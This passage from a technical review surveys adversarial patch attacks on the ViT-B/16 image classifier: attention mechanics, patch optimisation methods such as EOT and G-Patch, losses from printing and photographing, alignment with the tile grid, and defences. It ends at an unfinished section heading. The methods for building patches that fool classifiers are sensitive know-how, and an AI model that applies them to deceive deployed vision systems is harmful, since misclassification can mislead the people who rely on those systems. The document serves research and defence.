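# Physical adversarial patches against the ViT-B/16 image classifier: evidence across scenes, distances, angles and lighting

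## Vision transformers, adversarial patches and what a physical test adds

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that causes an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, to mislabel pictures that contain it. An attacker computes the pattern, prints it and places it near an object, without touching the object or the computer that runs the classifier. Researchers built the first patches against convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters across an image. Vision transformers, a newer family, divide the image into squares and relate the squares to one another, so findings about CNNs may not apply to them. ViT-B/16 is a standard vision transformer and a frequent target in this research. In most experiments on it, researchers paste the patch into image files. They print and photograph the patch in far fewer, even though printing, lighting, the lens and the phone's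 software can all alter a real patch before its image reaches the classifier.

### How ViT-B/16 classifies an image

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a neural network designed for text, to images with as few changes as they could. In the name ViT-B/16, B stands for the "base" model size and 16 for the width in pixels of the square tiles into which the model divides an image. The model takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels and divides it into a grid of 14 × 14 = 196 tiles. The literature calls these tiles "patches", but this report uses "tile" to avoid confusion with the attacker's patch.

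A tile holds 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to produce the tile's token, a vector that is also 768 numbers long. It adds a learned vector to each token for the tile's place in the grid, which nothing else in the sequence records. It then puts a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image, at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens.

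These tokens pass through twelve layers in sequence. In each layer, self-attention first mixes information between tokens, and a small two-layer network then transforms each token separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the class token into one score per label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. A tile can therefore affect the label only if attention carries its information to the class token.

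The name ViT-B/16 covers several sets of trained weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained versions at 224 pixels on image collections of different sizes, and by default fine-tuned them at 384 pixels. The tile width stayed the same, so the larger input has 576 tiles instead of 196. A patch result is specific to the weights and input size the experimenter used.

### Self-attention with three tokens

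A layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with each key (it multiplies the entries pairwise and adds up the results) and divides it by √d to get a score, where d is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the matrices Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values.

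*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, says the division is there because long vectors probably make the dot products so large that softmax barely responds to small changes, which hampers training. ViT-B/16 runs twelve of these computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, with d = 64.

A toy example with invented numbers shows what a patch can do here. It uses the class token, a tile that shows part of a coffee cup and a tile that shows bare tabletop, with d = 4 and so √d = 2. The table tracks the class token's query, first on the clean image and then with a patch over the tabletop tile.

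| Token | Dot product, clean | Weight, clean | Dot product, patched | Weight, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 2 | 0.212 | 2 | 0.017 |
| Cup tile | 4 | 0.576 | 4 | 0.047 |
| Table tile | 2 | 0.212 | 10 | 0.936 |

Suppose each value holds two numbers, evidence for "cup" and evidence for "toaster". The cup tile's value is (1, 0) and the other two tokens' values are (0, 0), so the clean output is (0.576, 0). A patch that changes only the table tile's value, to (0, 1), produces (0.576, 0.212), and "cup" still leads. A patch that also changes the key, as in the last two columns, produces (0.047, 0.936). The exponential can also hurt the attacker by magnifying the effect of a drop in the patch's dot product. If printing and photography reduced it from 10 to 4, the cup and the patch would get equal weight and "toaster" would lose its lead.

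In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) described this weakness in real models, where a patch can shift one key towards the queries of most other tokens and so draw their attention at once. They also found that ordinary attacks hardly exploit it. These attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes most increase the model's error. In the vision transformers the researchers examined, the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights was typically about twenty times smaller than the part that runs through the values. They therefore optimised the dot products directly, with full access to the model and with the patch at a location fixed in advance.

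### The adversarial patch and its optimisation

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the patch as an alternative to attacks that change every pixel of one image by a small amount. Their attack replaces a region of the image completely and leaves the rest alone. Since the pattern does not depend on the picture around it, an attacker needs no knowledge of the scene beforehand. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, writes the pasting step in what is now a common form:

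x′ = M·p + (1 − M)·x

Here x is the original image, p is the pattern on a canvas of the same size, and M is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The result has the patch's pixels where M is 1 and the original image's pixels everywhere else. The formula doesn't model shadow, tint or blur, so a patch pasted into a photo of a dim room is as bright as one pasted into a photo of a sunny street.

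Expectation over transformation (EOT) puts some of that variation back. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it for altered images and objects. With z for the altered version of an original x, y for the label the attacker wants and t for a random transformation, the method searches for the z that maximises

E[log P(y | t(z))] − λ·E[d(t(z), t(x))]

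E denotes an average over the transformations, and d measures how different two pictures look. The optimiser searches for the version of the picture that maximises the classifier's average confidence in the target label across random rotations, scalings and lighting changes, minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for looking different from the original. It estimates the average by drawing new transformations at every step.

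A patch does not have to resemble anything, so Brown and colleagues dropped the penalty that enforces resemblance. They searched for the patch p that maximises E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))], where ŷ is the target label and A applies the transformation t to the patch and pastes it into the background image x at location l. The expectation averages over images and locations as well as transformations.

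The average covers only the variation the designer chose to include. For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues let brightness vary by a factor of 0.5 to 2 but camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. They state that the method does not guarantee results outside the chosen range. How much EOT helps must be measured. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) found that a version of EOT with realistic geometry makes a patch work from more views.

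Brown and colleagues also printed a patch and placed it on a table. VGG16, a CNN, labelled a photograph of the tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence without the patch and "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. The demonstration included a video but no success rate over many photographs. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app it had not been optimised for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

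### Types of attack and the counting of successes

The toaster sticker was a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the classifier outputs one chosen wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so the same photographs can give quite different success rates under the two definitions. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and took 100 photographs of it. The classifier labelled 82% of them as a rifle, the target, 16% as some other wrong object and 2% as a turtle. The targeted success rate was therefore 82% and the untargeted rate 98%. For a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, the rates were 59% and 90%.

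Attacks also differ in how much they have to generalise and in what access the attacker has to the target model. A universal patch should work on many images and scenes, whereas a single-scene patch needs to work only on the picture for which it was optimised, which is much easier. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights to compute gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the patch on other models and hopes that it also works on the target, as when Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four networks and tried it on a fifth. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), which tabulates earlier attacks by such properties, notes that an attack with no reported transfer may never have been tested on a second model.

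The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images on which the attack reaches its goal. Shao counts only the images that the model labels correctly without a patch, and reports the share of these that receive the target label with the patch. Suppose a model labels 150 of 200 test images correctly without a patch. With the patch, it gives the target label to 90 of those 150 and to 20 of the other 50. Shao's ASR is 90/150 = 60%, while the ASR over all images is 110/200 = 55%.

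The choice of which images to count can move an attack's measured success rate much further, in either direction. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) added faint noise across the whole surface of images, then printed and photographed them. One set contained 102 randomly chosen images. The other contained only images whose digital files the classifier labelled correctly when clean and confidently mislabelled when altered. With a simple one-step attack, the classifier mislabelled 64% of the photographs in the random set and 95% in the selected set. With a more finely tuned attack, it mislabelled 40% in the random set and 12.5% in the selected set, probably because the changes that worked best in the files were too delicate to survive being photographed. The researchers also discarded whole photographs, up to a tenth of them, when software could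 not find the page's corner markers.

Results for an untargeted attack need one more correction, because classifiers make mistakes even without an attack. In the random set for the finely tuned attack, the classifier also mislabelled 29% of the photographs of clean images. Yuan and Zhang correct for such errors by measuring attack gain, which is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it under the same viewing conditions. The same subtraction here reduces the 40% failure rate to a gain of 11 percentage points.

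### From the file to the prediction

Suppose a patch file 80 pixels wide makes ViT-B/16 classify an image of a coffee cup as "toaster" when it is pasted beside the cup. The attacker then prints the patch on A4 paper with an office laser printer, lays it next to a real cup and photographs them with a phone, much as Shao did.

A printer cannot reproduce every colour that an image file can store. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) compared patch files with photographs of their prints from an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. On average, 99% of the pixels differed, and the largest single difference averaged 221 on a scale of 255. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) explains two penalties that designers use during optimisation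 to try to limit such losses. The non-printability score discourages colours that a printer cannot match, and total variation discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The printed sheet may also curl, and a glossy one may reflect a lamp as a white spot that hides part of the pattern.

Room lighting then tints and dims the print. In simulations by Kurakin and colleagues, changes in brightness and contrast undid few of the attacks (fewer than 5% for two of the three methods), whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80–90% of the finely tuned ones. Their perturbations were faint, and a high-contrast patch may hold up better. Still, the result suggests that the next steps are more likely than lighting to weaken a patch.

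Fine detail blurs when the focus is off or the hand moves. Distance and angle determine how large the patch appears and how much its square shape flattens. The sensor also adds noise. When Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanging scene every 30 seconds with an iPhone 16, between 68% and 79% of the pixels changed from one picture to the next. The phone's software then turns the raw sensor reading into a colour picture, and this processing varies between phones. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) reports that different processors produced distinct perturbations from the same altered raw image.

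Cropping and resizing remove the most pixels. If the phone delivers 4,000 × 3,000 pixels and the software cuts out a central square, each pixel of the 224 × 224 input represents about 180 pixels of the photograph. A patch near the edge may fall outside the square. The patch must span 36% of the square's width to be 80 pixels wide in the input, as intended. At twice that distance, it is 40 pixels wide, or two and a half tiles. Bagley and colleagues point out that shrinking averages neighbouring colours and so erases the fine pattern on which an attack may depend. The position of the tile grid on the patch also depends on where the camera points, and Shao notes that a shift of one pixel can sharply reduce the success of patches optimised to match the grid.

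Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, treat the path from printer to cropped photograph as a single function d, which nobody can write down exactly, so the classifier f receives d(x) instead of x. They tested six images with faint added noise on a CNN that recognised five of the six clean images, both as files and as photographs. Under their strongest purely digital attack, the CNN recognised none of the files and two of the photographs. When they fed photographs of each print back into the optimisation, it recognised none of the photographs either. An attacker who can practise with the real printer and camera can therefore recover some of the effect lost in printing and photographing.

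Patches have sometimes lost much of their effect when printed. Biton and colleagues tested two object detectors, programs that locate objects as well as name them, on five objects from half a metre away. Average confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.66 with patches pasted into the image files, but only to 0.90 with the same patches printed. Printing can also change which design works best. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that strips laid around a car worked best in files, while a sheet on its roof worked best in reality. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reports a simulated success rate of 12.1% and an upper bound of 13.3% for the physical rate. These figures are compatible with no loss of effect, but the sample was too small to detect one.

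None of these tests of printed patches attacked a vision transformer. *Vision Transformers* (2025) studied how patches made against CNN detectors transfer to transformer classifiers, but it showed the effect only in digital images and left printed tests under varied light and angles to future work. A physical test would show whether a patch that fools ViT-B/16 in edited image files still fools it after the patch is printed, lit and photographed with a phone, and the photo is resized.

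## Digital experiments with patches aligned to the model's tiles

In much of the early work on adversarial patches for vision transformers, from 2021 and 2022, researchers aligned the patch's edges with those of the model's tiles and optimised the patch for one image at that one place. The attacker then controls every pixel behind one token and disturbs no other tile, an advantage that would be lost with a camera. Under these conditions, a patch covering 0.5% of the picture defeats ViT-B/16 almost every time, but a patch moved by a single pixel almost always fails. The experiments do not support the broad conclusion drawn from this failure, that patches for transformers could hardly work in the physical world.

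### Transformers and CNNs trained alike

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compares transformers with CNNs. Such a comparison can easily mislead, because a model's robustness depends on its training as well as its architecture. In the paper's preliminary test on ResNet18, a small CNN, two changes to how the network normalises its weights and activations raised the success rate of a one-patch attack from 35.9% to 71.1%.

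They therefore trained their models in matched pairs, DeiT-small with ResNet50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet18. The DeiT models are transformers, smaller relatives of ViT-B/16 with the same tile and input sizes, and the ResNets are CNNs. The models in each pair had the same training recipe and similar accuracy. DeiT-small labelled 79.85% of clean images correctly, and ResNet50 78.79%.

To attack a tile, the researchers filled it with random noise and adjusted its pixels over 10,000 steps, each meant to increase the model's error on the correct label. The pixels could take any colour. The attack was untargeted. Its success rate is the share of images the model mislabelled, out of those that both models in the pair labelled correctly without a patch.

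| Tiles attacked | DeiT-small | ResNet50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |

Four tiles make up about 2% of the image. Targeted attacks toward a randomly chosen wrong label were harder, but DeiT-small was again more vulnerable than ResNet50. A one-tile patch succeeded on 24.9% of images with DeiT-small and on 7.4% with ResNet50.

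The transformer DeiT-small withstood natural corruptions better than ResNet50, so its weakness was specific to optimised patterns. When the researchers applied blur, noise and other natural corruptions to 160 of the 196 tiles, DeiT-small mislabelled 22.1% of the images, compared with 43.4% for ResNet50.

### The attention account

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to self-attention. A transformer can give a blurred tile a low weight and rely on the other tiles. An optimised patch can instead receive a high weight, and its content then spreads to the other tokens, as in the coffee-cup example.

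Gu and colleagues' measurements support a moderate version of this account. They computed how strongly the score for the correct label depended on each pixel. The most influential pixel in the image lay inside a one-tile patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet50. The patch held 1.98% of the total influence in DeiT-small and 0.42% in ResNet50. One tile covers 0.51% of the image, so the patch's share of the influence in DeiT-small was about four times its share of the area, but 98% of the influence still lay elsewhere. When they derive a defence from the account, they make the much stronger assumption that the attacked tile's attention weight is close to 1.

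Comparisons with other architectures are more informative, and suggest that the weakness comes from attention across the whole image rather than from the tiles. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into tiles as a vision transformer does, but has no attention. Attacking one tile fooled it on 31.36% of images, close to the rate for ResNet50. Swin, a transformer that computes attention only within local windows, was about as robust as the CNNs. This evidence isn't conclusive, because these models also differ from DeiT in other ways, and Shao later found Swin easier to fool than ViT-B/16 with a different kind of patch.

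### Attacks aimed at the attention scores

Lovisotto and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 itself. They put a 16 × 16 patch over the top left tile of each of 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They optimised a separate patch for each image in 250 steps. They measured accuracy under attack, the share of all 1,000 images that the model still labelled correctly.

| Attack on ViT-B/16 | Accuracy |
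|---|---|
| No patch | 85.0% |
| Standard gradient attack | 13.5% |
| Standard attack with momentum | 3.1% |
| Momentum and a loss on the attention scores | 0.1% |

With momentum, each step follows a running average of recent gradients, which makes the search steadier. Momentum accounts for most of the fall from 13.5% to 0.1%, but the attention loss also cuts accuracy without it, from 13.5% to as little as 2.6%. The position of the patch made little difference, and the strongest attack left 0.2% accuracy with the patch in the middle of the image. ResNet50 was more sensitive to position. The standard attack with momentum left it at 49.0% accuracy with a corner patch and 31.1% with a central one.

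The extra loss makes up for the weak gradient through the attention weights. Let X be the matrix of tokens, A(X) the attention weights and W the matrix that turns tokens into values. One head's output is then A(X)·X·W. By the product rule, Lovisotto and colleagues write its gradient as

[(∇A(X))·X + A(X)·1]·W

where 1 is a matrix of ones. The first term describes the change in the weights, and the second describes the change in the values while the weights stay fixed. When the first term is about twenty times smaller, as it typically is, the optimiser treats the weights almost as constants.

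Softmax causes this imbalance. If a token has weight w, the slope of w with respect to the token's own score is w(1 − w), which is close to zero when w is near 0 or 1. If the patch's token starts with a weight of 0.001, the slope is also about 0.001, so a small increase in the score barely changes the weight. But an increase of 10 multiplies the token's exponential by about 22,000 and raises its weight to 0.96. An optimiser that follows the local slope gets little signal to raise the score that far.

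The attention loss avoids the problem by using the scores before softmax. For one head, it is

L = (1/n)·Σⱼ (qⱼ·k)/√d

where k is the key of the patch's token and qⱼ are the queries of all n tokens. Maximising L brings the patch's key closer to the queries on average. The researchers rescaled the queries and keys to make the heads comparable, combined the heads and layers with a formula that favours the largest values, and added the result to the ordinary loss. The rescaling proved essential. Without it, the same attack with momentum left ViT-B/16 at 81.6% accuracy, barely below its clean score.

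This finding is compatible with Gu and colleagues' report that their ordinary patches attracted attention, although the two seem to conflict. The factor of twenty describes the typical case, but in the last layer of ViT-B/16 the first term was about a quarter as large as the second. Changes to the values in one layer also alter the queries and keys of the next, so an ordinary attack probably shifts attention partly as a side effect.

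Lovisotto and colleagues also reported results that matter for printed patches. In a targeted attack on ViT-B/16, the attention loss raised success only from 42.7% to at most 43.6%. Smaller patches were much less effective, with accuracy at 6.3% for patches 12 pixels wide and 50.1% for patches 8 pixels wide, even though the researchers optimised new patches for each size. A printed patch shrinks in the image as the camera moves away, but it is not optimised again for the smaller size.

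At about the same time, *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) exploited the same weakness differently, by first selecting the tile that received the most attention in the fifth layer. It also added a loss on the attention weights, but measured them after softmax. On 2,500 ImageNet images, with the tile choice alone, attacking one tile left DeiT-small with 6.25% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 24.00%. For the larger DeiT-base, the attention loss reduced accuracy only from 22.12% to 18.95%, and only after removing the part of its gradient that worked against the main loss. Adding the two losses without this correction left accuracy at 63.46%.

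When Lovisotto and colleagues used this loss in their own set-up, with the patch in the fixed corner, ViT-B/16 kept 17.5% accuracy. Their attack with momentum and no attention loss was stronger, reducing accuracy to 3.1%. They attribute the weaker result to the same vanishing slope, since the slope of a loss computed after softmax has to pass back through the softmax.

Fu and colleagues also found that the transformer is weaker than the CNN only under strong attacks. When they limited each pixel in the attacked tile to a change of 8 levels out of 255, DeiT-small kept 66.83% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.16%. A printed patch completely covers what is behind it, so the results without this limit are closer to a physical attack.

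Researchers have since extended these attacks to object-detection transformers. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), the attacks work only on global dot-product attention, the kind in ViT-B/16, which compares every token with every other. Deformable attention, which samples a few chosen locations for each token, required a different design with two patches, one of which redirects the sampling towards the other.

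### Moving a finished patch

Gu and colleagues then moved finished one-tile patches within the same image without optimising them again. The table shows the patches' success rates after each shift.

| Shift in pixels (x, y) | DeiT-small | ResNet50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.27% | 0.06% | 2.54% | 0.22% |
| (1, 0) | 0.28% | 0.06% | 2.30% | 0.19% |
| (1, 1) | 0.21% | 0.08% | 2.11% | 0.15% |
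| (0, 16) | 8.43% | 0.31% | 29.15% | 0.46% |
| (16, 0) | 8.13% | 0.18% | 28.37% | 0.49% |
| (16, 16) | 4.97% | 0.35% | 21.23% | 0.49% |
| (0, 32) | 4.26% | 0.48% | 18.19% | 0.56% |
| (32, 0) | 3.88% | 0.40% | 17.32% | 0.68% |

For the transformers, a shift of 16 pixels did far less harm than a shift of one because of how ViT-style models form tokens. A 16-pixel shift moves the whole pattern into a neighbouring tile, where the model multiplies it by the same matrix, so the token changes only in the vector that records its position. A one-pixel shift is hardly visible, but it pushes one of the pattern's sixteen columns into the next tile. The model then multiplies each pixel in the other fifteen columns by the matrix entries it previously applied to the adjacent pixel, which can make the token quite different.

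Gu and colleagues call a patch moved by a whole tile "highly effective", which is too strong a description of a success rate of about 8% on DeiT-small. They do not state which images they counted in this test, so the figure may not be strictly comparable with the original 61.5%. Even so, 8% is clearly higher than 0.27%.

The same pattern held for larger patches, which were 112 pixels wide and covered a quarter of the image. A horizontal or vertical shift of 4 pixels reduced the attack's success rate on DeiT-small to between 5% and 6%, while a shift of 16 pixels, or one whole tile, left it at about 35%. On ResNet50, the success rate was between 4.5% and 7.25% for every shift, so whole-tile shifts had no advantage.

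### Whether a patch has to be aligned

Shao concluded from results like these that the need for alignment made physical patches for transformers "impractical". The worry is reasonable, because the framing of a photograph determines where the tile grid falls. Even a patch that appeared at exactly the right size and without tilt could sit at any of 16 horizontal and 16 vertical offsets from the grid. Only one of those 256 combinations is aligned, so an attack that needed alignment would almost never work.

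The shift test shows that a finished patch fails when it moves, but it does not show that every patch must be aligned to work. The ResNet50 results are a strong reason not to draw that second conclusion, because ResNet50 does not cut its input into tiles, yet its patches did even worse after a one-pixel shift, with a success rate of 0.06%. Printed patches can still fool CNNs, as Brown and colleagues' toaster patch did. They had optimised it over many images and positions, whereas Gu and colleagues optimised each patch for a single image and position. Gu and colleagues' one-tile patches also failed when pasted into other images, with success rates of 2.1% on DeiT-small and 3.5% on ResNet50. Patches fitted so closely to one image would probably fail after almost any change.

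The same researchers also tested unaligned patches by placing tile-sized patches at random positions, where a patch usually overlaps several tiles. These fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images, compared with 61.5% for aligned patches. The attack succeeded about a fifth less often without alignment, but DeiT-small was still easier to fool than the CNN.

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, also tested what might seem the worst position for the attacker. They centred 16 × 16 patches on the corners where four tiles meet, so that each patch covered only a quarter of each of the four tiles. For every image, they briefly optimised a patch at each of the 169 such positions, then continued with the most promising fifth. They did the same for the 196 aligned positions. On 1,000 images, both kinds of patch reduced DeiT-small's accuracy to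 0.0%, so the attack could succeed without alignment. Alignment still helped, because aligned patches raised the model's error considerably more on average.

Croce and Hein's stronger attack also weakens the claim that transformers are much more vulnerable than CNNs. When the attack used the more effective of the two placements for each image, ResNet-50 kept only 1.2% accuracy, almost the same as DeiT-small. With the patch in the same fixed corner, DeiT-base kept 13.1% accuracy under Lovisotto and colleagues' attention-based attack but 0% under Croce and Hein's. Croce and Hein also cite Bai and colleagues, who found that transformers and CNNs were about equally robust to patches after similar training. The twofold gap that Gu and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to the strength of their attack and the patch positions they chose.

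The optimiser was given the exact grid position of each of these unaligned patches, an advantage it would not have with a printed patch. A printed patch needs a single pattern that works at many offsets, sizes and angles. EOT can search for such a pattern, but these experiments did not use it. They remove the theoretical objection to physical patches on ViT-B/16, but they do not show that a physical patch works.

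### Defences built on the attention account

If a patch succeeds by attracting attention, limiting that attention should protect the model. Three defences introduced between 2021 and 2026 use or adapt this idea. Their developers tested them on image files, but not on photographs of printed patches.

Gu and colleagues proposed the simplest defense, smoothed attention, which divides every score by a temperature T greater than 1 before softmax to bring the weights closer together. In the coffee-cup example, raising T to 1.3, the highest temperature they plotted, would lower the patch's weight from 0.936 to 0.873 and raise the cup's from 0.047 to 0.087. The change in one layer is modest, but it could accumulate over ViT-B/16's twelve layers. On DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny, smoothing reduced the success of one-tile patches and seldom lowered accuracy on clean images. The researchers took this as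 confirmation of their account. It is reasonable support because they intervened on attention itself, but they used the ordinary gradient attack. An attack using Lovisotto and colleagues' loss on the attention scores would be a harder test.

Later evidence fits the idea, although it does not come from adversarial patches. *PatchGuard* (2025) reports that a ViT-base model was less vulnerable to attack on brain scans where each token spread its attention over more of the other tokens. This is a correlation across groups of images.

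*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) relied much less on attention. It first applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with a typical value from its surroundings, giving more weight to pixels that are similar, close by and prominent in an attention map. A vision transformer then classifies many partial views of the filtered image, and each classification counts as a vote, so a small patch can corrupt only some votes. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the correct label wins by a set margin.

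With four patches in the corners, each covering 1% of the image, Filtered-ViT had a robust accuracy of 46.3%, against 31.2% for Smoothed-ViT, an earlier system that votes in the same way but without the filter. On clean images, their accuracies were 79.8% and 63.3%. Filtered-ViT's clean figures are puzzling because they range from 67.5% to 85.1% depending on the number and size of the patches, although a clean image contains none. Attention contributed only part of the benefit. In a separate test, removing the attention map lowered robust accuracy from 51.7% to 48.3%, while restricting the filter to a single window size lowered it to 45.6%.

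The filter's largest window is 7 pixels wide, and a 1% patch in a 224-pixel image is about 22 pixels wide. Over much of the patch, the window therefore contains only patch pixels, so the filter can blur the fine pattern but cannot restore the image behind it. Khanal and colleagues report no attack optimised to survive the filter. Their "real-world" cases are medical scans with natural flaws, such as a pacemaker that an ordinary vision transformer misclassified as a lung mass in 74% of trials and Filtered-ViT in 36%.

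*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on ViT-B/16. Its defence checks for unusual tokens before the first attention layer. It converts each token's values into a probability distribution and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far this is from the average for clean images at the same position. It then alters the most unusual tokens with a random combination of operations that shrink or flatten their values, aiming to alter enough tokens to cover at least half the patch. For a patch of 40 × 40 pixels, this takes at least four tokens, since each covers at most 256 of the 1,600 pixels.

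On ImageNet, such a patch reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy from 80.5% to 3.6%, and the defence restored it to 78.8%. The defended model scored 80.1% on clean images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the optimiser kept the patch's tokens within the normal range and accounted for the random operations. They report that this attack lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline.

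These figures need independent confirmation, because the published tables contain errors. The eight figures given for each of two, three and four simultaneous patches under one attack are identical to those for single patches of different sizes under another attack. One accuracy is given as 100.3%. The threat model assumes that a patch still works after it is printed and photographed, but the experiments do not test that assumption. Printing would also change the token statistics the detector uses, which could make the patch easier or harder to find.

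## Digital experiments with patches placed at random positions

In the aligned experiments, the attacker always knew where the patch would fall on the tile grid. Shao removed this condition by optimising a single patch over many images and pasting it at a random position each time. ViT-B/16 gives the attacker's chosen label to 97.1% of images when this patch, called the G-Patch, covers about an eighth of the picture, and to 6.7% when it covers about a twentieth. Later experiments confirm that a patch can work without alignment, but their results conflict on which transformers are most vulnerable and whether Shao's method of producing the patch is necessary.

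### How G-Patch works

Shao does not adjust the patch's pixels directly. A small neural network, the generator, produces them from a vector of random numbers. The first of its five convolutional layers reshapes the vector into a small grid of features, and the other four enlarge and refine the grid until it is the size of the patch. The last layer can output any number u, but a pixel value has to stay within a fixed range, so each output passes through the function

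Th(u) = k·tanh(u) + k

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value lies between 0 and 2k. With the default k = 0.5, outputs of −1, 0 and 1 give pixel values of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. A smaller k makes the patch darker, and Shao tested this separately.

The second step pastes the patch at a random row and column. An 80-pixel patch has 145 × 145 possible positions in a 224-pixel image, and only about one in 210 of them lines up with the tiles. Only the position varies, and the patch always appears upright, flat and at full size.

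The victim model, for example ViT-B/16 with its weights frozen, then computes the probability of the target label ŷ. The objective is

L = log P(ŷ | T(p, x))

where T pastes the patch p into the image x. Shao calls L a loss, which an optimiser would normally minimise, but minimising this one would push the target's probability towards zero. The optimiser has to maximise L, the target's log-probability. It follows the gradient back through the victim model and the pasted pixels to the generator, and changes only the generator's weights. The attacker therefore needs full access to the victim model.

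The logarithm favours patches that work at every position. Suppose one patch gives the target a probability of 0.9 at half the positions and 0.001 at the other half. Its average log-probability is −3.5. A second patch that gives the target a probability of 0.3 at every position has an average of −1.2, so it ranks higher, although its average probability is lower.

Shao describes the layout as similar to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator competes with a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. In G-Patch the victim model takes the second network's place, but it is not trained, so the two don't compete. The objective is essentially the one Brown and colleagues used for their toaster patch. The main difference is that Shao optimises the weights of a network that generates the patch, whereas Brown and colleagues optimised the patch itself.

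### Success by patch size

The table shows the targeted ASR on the images that each model labelled correctly without a patch. ViT-L/16 is a larger model with the same tile width as ViT-B/16, and Swin-B is the base-size Swin.

| Patch width | Share of the image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
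| 80 pixels | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

Shao kept the best patch from 40 rounds of training but does not say whether it was chosen using images separate from the test images, so the rates may slightly overstate how well the patches work. The conclusion that larger models are inherently more robust rests on a comparison of just two models. Each row describes a different patch, optimised at that size, so the table does not show how a single patch would perform at smaller sizes.

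The tile grid may help explain why success drops sharply between 64 and 48 pixels. A patch n tiles wide that is misaligned with the grid in both directions covers only (n − 1)² tiles completely. That leaves 16 complete tiles for the 80-pixel patch, 9 for the 64-pixel patch and 4 for the 48-pixel patch. The tiles along the edge contain part of the pattern and part of the surrounding image.

Lovisotto and colleagues needed to cover only 0.5% of the image, but they accepted any wrong label and optimised a new patch for each image at a known position. A G-Patch has to produce one chosen label on many images, wherever it is placed. Gu and colleagues left universal patches out of their study because one-tile versions rarely fooled a model.

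Noselidze, at Charles University in Prague, built a version of the random-position attack and also found consistently high success with patches 64 and 80 pixels wide. With patches of 16 and 32 pixels, success depended on placement, and designs that used the tile grid did better. This fits the number of complete tiles each patch covers, since an unaligned 32-pixel patch covers one and an unaligned 16-pixel patch covers none.

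In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used a different generator, which alters a real picture. Their objective combines the target label's probability with two penalties that keep the patch looking like the original picture. They placed the patch at random, at the centre of the image, or at the spot that mattered most for the target label according to a heat map from ResNet-50. The table shows how often ViT-B/16 gave the target label.

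| Placement | 32-pixel patch | 64-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.53% | 57.91% |
| Centre | 95.73% | 53.88% |
| Heat map | 89.32% | 99.98% |

The rates for random placement are in line with Shao's. The other two placements give the attacker help that a printed patch would not have. With the heat map, the patch moves to a new spot for each image. Centring keeps the patch in one place but happens to align it with the tiles, because a centred 32-pixel patch starts 96 pixels, or exactly six tiles, from the edge of the image. Alignment can't fully explain the high rate at the centre, since DenseNet-121, a CNN without tiles, also gave the target label far more often with the 32-pixel patch at the centre (90.46%) than at random positions (29.41%).

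These figures are only a rough guide. Kazoom and colleagues define their success measures in two incompatible ways. They report 57.91% in one table and 97.91% in another for what appears to be the same random-placement test. Their random-placement results for 32-pixel patches on ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 are also identical to the last digit.

### The disagreement over Swin

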